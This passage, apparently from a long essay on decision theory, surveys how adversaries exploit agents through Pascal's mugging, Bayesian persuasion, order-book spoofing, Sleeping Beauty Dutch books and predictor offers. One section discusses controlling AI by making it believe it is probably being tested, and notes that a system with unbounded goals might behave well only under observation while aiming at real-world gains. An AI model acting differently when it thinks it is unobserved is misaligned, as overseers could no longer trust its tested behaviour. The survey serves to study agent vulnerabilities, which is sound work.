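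Someone might defend paying by arguing that maximising expected utility does best in the long run. Kosonen tests this with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a bet on a heavily biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. If it lands heads, he will create an immense number of happy planets. The prize is so large that Pascal and his descendants always accept, 20 million times over a billion years. The chance that the coin ever lands heads is less than one in a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Their policy therefore almost certainly leads to a billion years of suffering and a worse outcome than refusing would have.

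In another version of the mugging, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that a policy of ignoring blackmail would deal with this version. But Bostrom's mugger offers a trade that is supposed to benefit both sides, so the policy would not apply.

### Should belief shrink as the promise grows?

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise to return ten times his money, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is much less likely to be kept, because he doubts the mugger has 20,000 livres. This first defence works against promises of money, but fails when the mugger claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, because Pascal's probability that the mugger has such powers and will use them as promised doesn't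 depend on how much he promises.

To be safe from every offer with a fee of one unit, an agent must assign a probability below 1/X to a promise of X units being kept, however large X is. For a promise of 10³⁰ units, the probability must be below 10⁻³⁰. So the agent must assign a probability of exactly zero to the claim that the mugger would deliver any amount he promised. An agent that updates by conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, so even overwhelming evidence of the mugger's powers would not change its mind.

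The economist Robin Hanson suggested a prior of this kind, a "leverage penalty" that makes a claim less probable in proportion to the number of people it says the agent can affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it might penalise such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention. The penalty is also vulnerable to forged evidence. If it only just matches the size of the promise, the offer starts near break-even, and a conjuring trick that makes the claim seem a hundred times more probable to the agent would justify a fee a hundred times larger.

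The possibility that some other being would reward Pascal for keeping his wallet cancels out the mugger's offer only if the two probabilities are almost identical. With 10³⁰ units at stake, a difference of 10⁻²⁸ between them is worth 100 units, and the mugger's own testimony might easily make that much difference.

The mugger may not need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. A prior that penalised only outlandish claims would not block this argument.

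### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Even a perfect prior would not solve the problem, which arises even when everyone knows the probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting them.

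Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
- A timid theory sometimes allows an agent to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a prize in order to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, when A is not better than C.

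An expected-value maximiser is reckless exactly when it places no upper limit on the value of prizes, and the mugger relies on this. Giving up transitivity could expose the agent to the dean's scheme if its preferences formed a cycle. A designer who wants to stop muggings therefore has reason to make the agent timid, either by capping its utilities or by having it ignore small probabilities.

### Bounded utility

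Suppose an agent values every dollar up to a gain of $1 million and nothing beyond that. If it believes the mugger with probability 10⁻²⁰, his promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁴ dollars to it, however large the promise is. It values a St Petersburg ticket at about $21, so it keeps any prize of $32 or more. McGee's list of bets also fails, because if utility is bounded and each new bet raises the agent's expected utility given the bets it has already taken, the whole list can't leave the agent worse off. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility require a bounded utility function, so on that view Pascal was already violating the norm by having an unbounded one.

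A bound on utility protects the agent only if it is low enough. An agent that capped its utility at 10³⁰ units would still give the mugger billions. A bound also does little against ordinary fraud. An agent capped at $1 million that thought a swindler had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest would still pay up to $1,000.

Russell and Isaacs found that a weaker condition is enough to stop the ticket swaps. The agent's preferences must contain no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, compared with some baseline. This condition permits some infinite values. In their example, Maggie satisfies it even though she values a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park, compared with staying at home. But she would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small, so a mugger who knew this could still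 exploit her with a large promise, even though she is protected against ticket swaps.

Bounded utility has counterintuitive implications when the stakes are very large. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws a winning raffle ticket, which has a 10% chance of happening. A timid theory, such as one with bounded utility, might say that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas ask what would happen if engineers changed the machine so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time, which seems much better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves no one. The timid theory says this is no better than the original machine, so its defender has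 to say that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

A bound can also make an agent's choices depend on matters it can't affect. If the world's total value is close to its maximum because wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost nothing. Kosonen shows that if an agent adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a bound, it will sometimes prefer a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

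These are serious objections to bounded utility as a theory of what is good. They matter much less for an agent that books travel or buys parts, because it never faces such stakes. Razdan raises the more practical difficulty that a reward such as more computing capacity might raise the bound. A designer could avoid this by fixing the bound in advance, whatever the agent's later capacity.

### Ignoring small probabilities

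The other way to be timid is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and several philosophers still defend versions of it. If the threshold is one in a million, Pascal can ignore the mugger whatever the mugger promises.

But an adversary can exploit the threshold itself. Suppose he offers the agent a cent to accept a contract with a one in two million chance of costing it $1 million. The agent ignores the risk and takes the cent, although the contract has an expected cost of 50 cents. If the agent accepts 10,000 such contracts on separate events, it collects $100 and takes on expected losses of $5,000. Defenders of thresholds have answered a similar objection by saying that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. Together, these contracts carry about a 0.5% chance of a loss, well above the threshold. But the agent must then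 recognise which contracts belong together, and the adversary has a strong incentive to disguise them.

The agent also has to decide what counts as a single outcome. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a 50% chance of ten happy years could count as one outcome or as a huge number of slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. They suggest a more careful rule, tail discounting, in which the agent sorts outcomes from worst to best and uses those at the extreme ends only to break ties. The agent's choices then no longer depend on how finely it divides outcomes, though the theory is still timid.

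Kosonen argues that agents that ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps because they violate the continuity and independence axioms. The pump for continuity works at the edge of the threshold. Suppose an agent ignores only probabilities below one in a million. A ticket with exactly a one in a million chance of $1 billion is worth $1,000 to the agent. It owns a coupon that has a 99.9% chance of turning into that ticket. The coupon's overall chance of winning the prize is just under one in a million, so the agent treats it as worthless and will pay, say, $900 to exchange it for the ticket. But the agent would almost certainly have got the ticket anyway, and the exchange raises its chance of winning by only one in a billion, which is worth $1 in expectation. Kosonen shows that also ignoring probabilities exactly at the threshold would not stop the scheme.

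Kosonen considers the pump for independence more damaging. Kosonen examines several ways to avoid it, including resolute choice, and finds none plausible as an account of rationality. Kosonen therefore concludes that the pump greatly undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. A program that reliably sticks to its plan would still keep its money, as it would against the dean.

### A threshold for AI agents

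Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Razdan uses a related idea to choose a probability threshold. An agent should estimate the probability that its own reasoning or perception has failed completely, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ for a well-designed system, and disregard any hypothesis less likely than that. It would discard every outcome below the threshold before making a decision. Razdan argues that a malfunction would always better explain any evidence for such a hypothesis, but leaves experiments to future work.

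This threshold would stop Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal believes with probability 10⁻¹⁶. But the argument for it would also have the agent dismiss hypotheses that it should come to believe. Suppose a lottery draws a 12-digit number at random. Each number has a 10⁻¹² probability of winning, which is below the threshold. Yet when the agent reads that a particular number has won, it should become almost certain that it did, because a malfunctioning agent would be no more likely to read that number than any other. Strong evidence can therefore make a hypothesis credible even if it starts out less likely than a malfunction.

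The estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ is also hard to reconcile with Razdan's definition of failure, which includes malicious deception, because deception is far more common than that. An agent that set the probability of deception at one in 1,000 would have to ignore every less likely hazard, such as a house fire in a given month. If the designer leaves deception out and keeps the threshold at 10⁻¹⁰, a mugger only needs a story that the agent believes with probability 10⁻⁹. A promise of 10¹² units would then be worth 1,000 units in expectation, and the mugger could promise more.

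Razdan suggests that a group of agents could safely use a lower threshold, because a majority of independent agents is much less likely to fail together than a single agent is to fail alone. Copies of one model are not independent, so they would not get this benefit. Razdan also recommends that designers optionally bound the agent's utility, so that a mugger whose claim gets past the threshold can't extract more simply by promising more.

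## How can information be used against an agent that updates by Bayes' rule?

An adversary who controls what an agent learns can sometimes steer it by giving it only true information, even if the agent updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. Unlike Pascal's mugger, this adversary doesn't need to make promises.

### A truthful test that convicts the innocent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

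If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

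The prosecutor finds this test by working backwards from the judge's threshold. If the test incriminated one more innocent defendant, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty would fall to 30/61, and the judge would acquit everyone. If it incriminated one fewer, he would get one fewer conviction.

The judge understands all this, including the prosecutor's motive, and by her own standard she does no worse than she would with no evidence. Without the test, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70. The prosecutor has steered her into convicting 30 innocent people she would otherwise have acquitted.

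Conditioning constrains the prosecutor in only one way. The judge's possible probabilities of guilt after the test, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. Here her probability of guilt ends up at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60%, and (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can design any test can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition.

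They also show how to find the sender's best result from a graph of his payoff against the receiver's belief. The most he can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest curve that lies on or above this graph and never bends upwards. In the example, the prosecutor's payoff is 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so at the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6.

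A sender can gain from persuasion if there is something he would tell the receiver if it were true, and if the receiver starts out preferring one action to all the others. When the receiver has a finite number of options, almost every prior meets the second condition. An AI agent that approves applications or makes purchases is in much the same position as the judge. One of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples is a software maker that offers a limited trial version of its product. A seller with a copy of the buying agent could find the agent's threshold by experiment and design the trial to reach it.

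The example assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would do equally well if he could withhold results, as long as the judge knew which test he had run and could verify anything he did report. They also prove that a sender who is free to lie or say nothing can't gain more than one who must report every result truthfully, because a rational receiver allows for possible lies.

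### Modelling the sender

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor produced his evidence. An agent that doesn't know how its evidence was produced is easier to mislead. Suppose a good component always passes a laboratory trial, a bad one passes 20% of the time, and a buying agent thinks that 30% of components are good. If the supplier ran one trial and the component passed, the agent should raise its probability that the component is good to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%. But if the supplier could run ten trials and report only a pass, a bad component would have an 89% chance of passing at least once. The same report should then raise the agent's probability only from 30% to 32%.

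As in the earlier example of the prize behind three doors, the agent has to condition on having been shown the fact, not just on the fact itself. This removes most of the supplier's benefit from selecting evidence, but only if the agent knows roughly how many trials the supplier ran. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol anyone, which makes it harder to hide failures.

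The judge already models the prosecutor perfectly, so better modelling wouldn't help her, but a stricter rule would. If she could bind herself to convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, the prosecutor's best test would incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, so she would judge about 97 of the 100 cases correctly. If she refused to consider anything except a perfect test, and the prosecutor believed her, she would be right every time, because he would rather have 30 convictions than none. But either rule might require her to acquit a defendant she thought 80% likely to be guilty, and a judge who maximised expected utility at each step would convict.

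The judge would do just as well if she refused to look at any evidence, because she judges 70 defendants correctly with or without the prosecutor's test. This is unusual, and happens only because he designed the test to be as useless to her as possible. Unless other people change their behaviour because the agent is looking, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that interprets it correctly, and it usually helps.

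### Fake orders in simulated markets

Traders have a strong reason to look at evidence that others might fake. An exchange's order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, which gives a trader some idea of what others think a security is worth. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. If he owns some shares, he can place fake buy orders, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell to them, and cancel the fakes. The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010. In 2015 its Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders, then replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

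*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studied spoofing in a simulated market for a single security, extending a model from an earlier paper of the same name by Wang and Wellman. Each market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who received noisy information about the security's underlying value and updated their estimates of it by Bayes' rule. Some ignored the order book. The others also estimated how likely an offer at each price was to succeed by counting recent accepted and rejected orders, which is simpler than full Bayesian conditioning. They then chose the price with the highest expected gain.

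The spoofer kept a buy order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid, in markets where the order book otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. It could cancel the order instantly, so nobody ever traded against it. Wang and colleagues ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, and the two in each pair differed only in whether they included the fake orders. In a separate test, the spoofer also bought a unit early and sold it later.

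| Average result | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total gains of traders who learned from the order book | −184 | −238 |
| Change in total gains of traders who ignored it | +19 | +40 |
| Manipulator's profit without fake orders | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Manipulator's profit with fake orders | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Prices rose in every setting after the fake orders appeared. The traders who learned from the book lost about 1% of the maximum possible combined gain of all traders in the smaller markets, and about 0.5% in the larger ones. The traders who ignored the book behaved as before and gained slightly because some of them sold at the inflated prices. The manipulator's profit rose by only about 4 units, far less than the learning traders lost, although it traded only one unit at a time.

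Other simulations suggest that a more careful spoofer could do more damage. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested fake orders in a market where ten agents used the order book to predict short-term price movements and traded alongside 1,000 others. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit. Gu et al. (2024) developed two spoofing strategies, one by reinforcement learning and one by tuning the settings of a fixed rule. Both were highly profitable and harmed the market more than Wang and colleagues' simple spoofer. A trading program may also learn to spoof without its designer intending it. In the model in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, a program learned to spoof more often when it was more tolerant of the risk of holding unsold stock.

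Ignoring the order book would fully protect a trader from fake orders, but the trader would also lose the information in honest ones. When Wang and colleagues let traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer learned from the order book, but in most settings some still did. Even after the spoofer's damage, markets with learning traders produced greater total gains than markets without them.

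A more selective defence by Wang and colleagues, which let traders ignore orders at one chosen price level, worked better. The fake orders had the most effect just behind the best offer. Traders who ignored the right level earned significantly more when the spoofer was present, and lost little when it was absent if they kept using the best offers. If the spoofer moved its orders further from the best offer, the orders had less effect. The exchange could also help by hiding the best one or two price levels from everyone. This increased traders' total gains when the security's value was moderately stable, but reduced them when it changed sharply, because traders then needed up-to-date information.

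Spoofing exploits the agent's ignorance more than it exploits conditioning. If a trader knew how often orders of each size and position were fake, and conditioned on that knowledge, fake orders would make the order book less informative but would not push the trader's estimates systematically too high or too low. A spoofer can therefore profit from misleading traders only while they misjudge how often he lies, whereas the prosecutor can persuade a judge whose beliefs about him are accurate.

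### Sleeping Beauty's bets

An adversary who can copy an agent or erase its memory can exploit it without misleading it. Philosophers study such cases through the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of that day, and wakes her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is.

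Philosophers disagree about what probability she should then give to heads. "Halfers" say one half, because she knew she would wake up whichever way the coin landed. "Thirders" say one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, and Casper gives a version with small sums. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, which she accepts because its expected value is $1.50. Each time she wakes, he offers a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she values this bet at (0.5 × $11) − (0.5 × $9) = $1 and accepts it every time. She ends up $2 poorer whether the coin lands heads (she loses $13 and wins $11) or tails (she wins $16 and loses $9 twice).

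A halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet. She treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day, so accepting means a 50% chance of winning $11 and a 50% chance of losing $18, for an expected loss of $3.50. A thirder who follows CDT refuses too, because a one in three chance of winning $11 and a two in three chance of losing $9 give an expected loss of about $2.33. Giving tails twice the probability of heads leads her to the same decision as the EDT halfer, who counts the tails loss twice. The philosopher R. A. Briggs proved that both combinations are safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind, as long as Beauty has the same information each time she wakes.

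*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer by arguing that the Dutch book works only on halfers who follow CDT and that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. But Conitzer (2015) showed in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that EDT is vulnerable to a different scheme when Beauty's information varies.

In Conitzer's version, the experimenter always wakes Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday and still erases her memory in between. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. Another determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 if it is the opposite colour, which has an expected value of $1. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's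 room is grey and wins $9 if it is the opposite colour.

| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Sunday bet | Room bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| Black | Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White | Black | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black | White | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows include exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that the probability that the second coin landed on opposite is two in three. If she follows CDT, she values the room bet at (2/3 × $9) − (1/3 × $24) = −$2 and refuses it. If she follows EDT, she reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since the colour makes no difference to the bet. She therefore expects to gain (2/3 × $18) − (1/3 × $24) = $4, so she accepts and always loses $2 overall.

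She makes this mistake because she counts only some of the black rooms. In a white room, she counts the $9 she would win in a black room if the second coin landed on "opposite". But she has ruled out the case in which her only coloured room is black, which is the one case where accepting in a black room loses money.

An EDT agent could escape the scheme by denying that its choice in a white room is evidence about its choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that we could add a brain scan showing that colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions, which would make this denial unreasonable. The scheme still works if she is only 99% sure she would choose the same way in both rooms.

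The bookmaker needs no secret information in either scheme. He could sleep, lose his memory and wake up along with Beauty, and still know which bet to offer. Beauty would lose even if she knew his whole plan in advance. Hitchcock also described a Dutch book against thirders that works only if the bookmaker knows it is Monday when Beauty doesn't. That scheme is a much weaker argument against being a thirder, though a real adversary would have no reason to avoid using such knowledge.

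### Software that someone can restart

Erasing a person's memory so neatly isn't practical, but an operator can shut down a program and restart it from a saved state. As Casper notes, the operator can also create the same situation by running several instances. Conitzer gives a version of his scheme without memory loss. Two identical Beauties share a bank account. One wakes in white rooms and the other in black ones. They can't communicate, and each assumes the other will choose as she does. If they follow EDT, they lose the same $2.

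Many AI agents start each session without a record of the others. Suppose a customer can open as many sessions as he likes with a company's trading agent, and all of them draw on one account. He could place a bet with the agent, toss a coin, then open one more session if it lands heads or two if it lands tails. Some irrelevant detail of his messages, such as a name, could serve the same purpose as the room's colour. The company would lose only $2 each time, but the customer could automate the scheme.

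Ordinary record-keeping would defeat many such schemes. If each session could see the account's earlier bets, the agent would know when it was facing the second bet of a pair. Sessions running at the same time wouldn't see each other's bets, so the company would need to limit their combined bets. A designer could also have the agent work out the combined result of all the bets it plans to take before it accepts the first one.

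Training may influence which of these mistakes an agent makes. Casper suggests that a system would learn to give halfer answers if its trainers rewarded correct guesses once per experiment, and thirder answers if they rewarded them once per awakening. A designer who scored an agent's forecasts either way might not realise that the choice affected which bets could exploit the agent.

### Being one of many simulations

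Someone who can run many copies of an agent can also change what it should believe about its surroundings. Suppose a company puts an agent through 999 tests that look exactly like real use, then deploys it once. If the agent knows these numbers and can't tell which run it is in, it should be 99.9% confident that it is being tested. Halfers and thirders agree about this case, because the number of copies doesn't depend on an unknown coin toss.

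Casper proposes using such beliefs to control advanced AI. If a system thought it was probably in a simulation, and that the people running the simulation would switch it off for misbehaving, it would have a reason to behave. He expects that the belief would fade if nobody ever intervened. The belief might also have little effect on a system with unbounded goals. As in Pascal's mugging, such a system might care most about the small chance that it was in the real world, where it could achieve vastly more.

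Some researchers argue that simulations could influence an agent even if those running them never contacted it and couldn't reach its universe. The argument concerns the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed for an ideal predictor that starts with no knowledge of the world. This prior gives some weight to every computer program that could generate the predictor's observations, and halves that weight for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

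Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this prior is "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the core of the argument: many of the programs contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the prior and will succeed. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains it with two imaginary universes, Predictoria, where the predictor lives, and Adversaria. The argument has five steps:

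1. A short program can generate a whole universe, and some universes with short programs, including Adversaria, produce intelligent life.
2. A civilisation in Adversaria wants to affect other universes, and works out that someone in Predictoria makes important decisions using the universal prior.
3. It runs many simulations of Predictoria that match the real history up to an important decision, then changes what happens next.
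4. The real predictor has seen nothing that distinguishes its world from the simulations. If a program that generates Adversaria and locates a simulation in it is about as short as one that generates Predictoria and locates the predictor, the prior gives them similar weight.
5. The predictor's forecasts therefore depend partly on what the civilisation has decided to do in its simulations. It might expect a disaster after every choice except the one that the civilisation wants.

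Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and others call this an acausal attack, because no signal passes between the universes. Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post by Wyeth, argued that the simulations could together greatly outweigh the real world. If Adversaria had the same laws of physics as Predictoria and ran a trillion simulations, each might get roughly as much weight as the real Predictoria. The civilisation could also abandon each simulation after interfering with it and start a new one from a later point in Predictoria's history, so an uneventful past would not show that the predictor was in the real world.

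Wyeth originally rejected the argument because he thought a predictor with good evidence that it is in a simulation ought to take this seriously. He changed his mind partly because the universal prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting. Under this prior, the observations could come from inside a star, so an honest program must use extra bits to pick out one camera or brain on one planet. A program for Adversaria can leave out much of this information, because the civilisation simulates only the places where someone makes important decisions.

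The argument needs many assumptions, however. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain people who care a great deal about universes they will never see. They might have to coordinate with civilisations that want different things. Predictoria must be simple enough for them to simulate, and the predictor must be able to work out what they want. Wyeth also expects the predictor to learn slowly that nobody is interfering, because few moments are easy to pick out as pivotal. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

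Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a discussion with Christiano under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. People inside a program can't observe which features of their world determine the program's output, so they would have to guess where to put their message. Cohen argued that however intelligent they were, they could do no better than chance on average. Christiano replied that they could use many methods at once, such as rearranging star-sized clumps of matter or building vast numbers of cameras, and ignore every output rule they couldn't influence. He thought the chance that at least one of these methods would work was higher than the chance that a random camera on an ancient planet was the program's output.

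No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* treats this as a problem for the attackers too, since the people inside the programs couldn't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who did. A real agent would have to approximate it, perhaps by considering only programs below a certain length and running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that such a predictor still behaves sensibly and has a similar limit on its total errors. Another replied that limiting running time would probably exclude accurate simulations of our universe. The predictor would then rely on shortcuts, and some of these might be prediction programs with goals of their own.

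A designer might tell an agent to act as though it were outside any simulation, because its choices have larger effects there. But the designer would have to define which hypotheses count as simulations, and an agent that was still learning what its users valued could learn the wrong values from a hypothesis that the definition missed. Another commenter suggested that the agent should refuse to do what the simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. The reply was that nothing marks a hypothesis as malign. The agent only expects most of its options to end in disaster, and it has no way to choose among them except by using its beliefs.

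## What can someone who predicts an agent take from it?

A predictor can profit from how an agent reasons about its own choice, whereas persuaders and spoofers target its beliefs about the world. The predictor can even explain the whole scheme to the agent beforehand. CDT and EDT are each vulnerable to such a scheme, but the scheme that works on one fails on the other.

### The Adversarial Offer

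In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she thought it would not buy. Only B2 contains money if she expected it to buy B1, and both boxes do if she expected it to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

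The buyer finds $3 in the box it takes only if the seller predicted its choice wrongly, which happens with probability 0.25. The seller therefore receives $1 and pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, gaining $0.25. An EDT buyer makes the same calculation and declines to buy.

A CDT buyer reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the boxes, so it uses the probabilities it had before taking its own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities total 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The buyer therefore expects to gain at least (0.5 × $3) − $1 = $0.50 from the more promising box, and buys it.

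After paying, the buyer treats its purchase as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. It buys even though it can foresee this regret.

The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and the prize is X dollars. The buyer values the better box at X/2 − 1 or more, which is positive if X is above 2. The seller pays out the prize with probability 1/2 − ε, so she profits if X is below 2/(1 − 2ε). Some prize satisfies both conditions whenever ε is above zero. At 55% accuracy, the prize must be between $2 and about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller gains 5.5 cents on average.

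### Paying to avoid the offer

A lucky buyer can still make money. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer knows all this, but can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT buyer treats its Tuesday choice like any other future event. It foresees that it will buy a box and that the box will probably be empty, so it expects to lose 25 cents. It pays 20 cents to avoid that loss, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

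A third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. This would answer the objection that the scheme is not a true Dutch book because the seller knows more than the buyer.

A defender of CDT might also say that an agent's point of view naturally changes over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor observed it, yet takes both boxes afterwards, because the observation ends its influence over the contents of the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

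### Can the buyer make itself unpredictable?

A seller needs only a slight edge in predicting a buyer who follows CDT. The most direct defence of CDT, that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, therefore works only if the buyer is completely unpredictable, and people are not. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors. After some 2.2 million rounds, its reported wins outnumbered its losses by 61% as of October 2020. *When to take one box, when to take two* analyses how a predictor could become significantly accurate in Newcomb's problem, and finds it plausible that people could face such a decision. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who can run its code can predict its choices with certainty.

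A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never gives an agent a reason to prefer the coin, because under CDT the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the better box is worth. If the boxes tie, a CDT agent that breaks ties alphabetically is still just as predictable. The seller can also remove the tie by adding a cent to one of the boxes.

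Ratificationism, a stricter version of CDT, allows only choices that still look best once the agent knows it will make them. Buying either box fails this test, because a buyer that knew it would buy one would rather have the other. Refusing also fails, because both boxes would then probably be full. Only the coin toss passes. But the seller may be able to predict that the buyer will toss a coin even if she can't predict the result, and if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, no choice passes the test.

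This response is less reliable against an ordinary CDT buyer, which might suspect that both boxes are empty and refuse to buy. The seller does better if she can watch the buyer decide. She fills the boxes as usual, then empties both if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin now causes a loss, so the CDT buyer won't toss one and again faces the original Adversarial Offer.

AI agents may be well placed to randomise. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that an artificial agent can almost always randomise in practice. To predict it, an adversary would need its code, the exact state of its random number generator, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. Randomising is an easy way to protect an agent whose workings are private, but the designer has to instruct the agent to do it, because CDT does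 not prescribe it.

### Versions of CDT that refuse to buy

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Schwarz denies that a proper version of CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the probabilities it had before it began to deliberate, but Schwarz thinks a choice must maximise expected utility at the moment the agent makes it. As the buyer leans towards either box, it becomes more confident that the seller predicted this, so the other box starts to look better. It can't rationally settle on either box, or on refusing, so it should stay undecided. If something the seller can't predict then settles the matter, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT buyer that refuses.

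If the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, no choice is stable, and neither is remaining undecided. Schwarz says that refusing is still intuitively better than buying, but he can understand someone who thinks that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. A program still has to do something. Unless it draws on outside randomness, its code determines how its indecision ends, and a seller with a copy can run it to see what happens. A further rule against buying anything protects the program.

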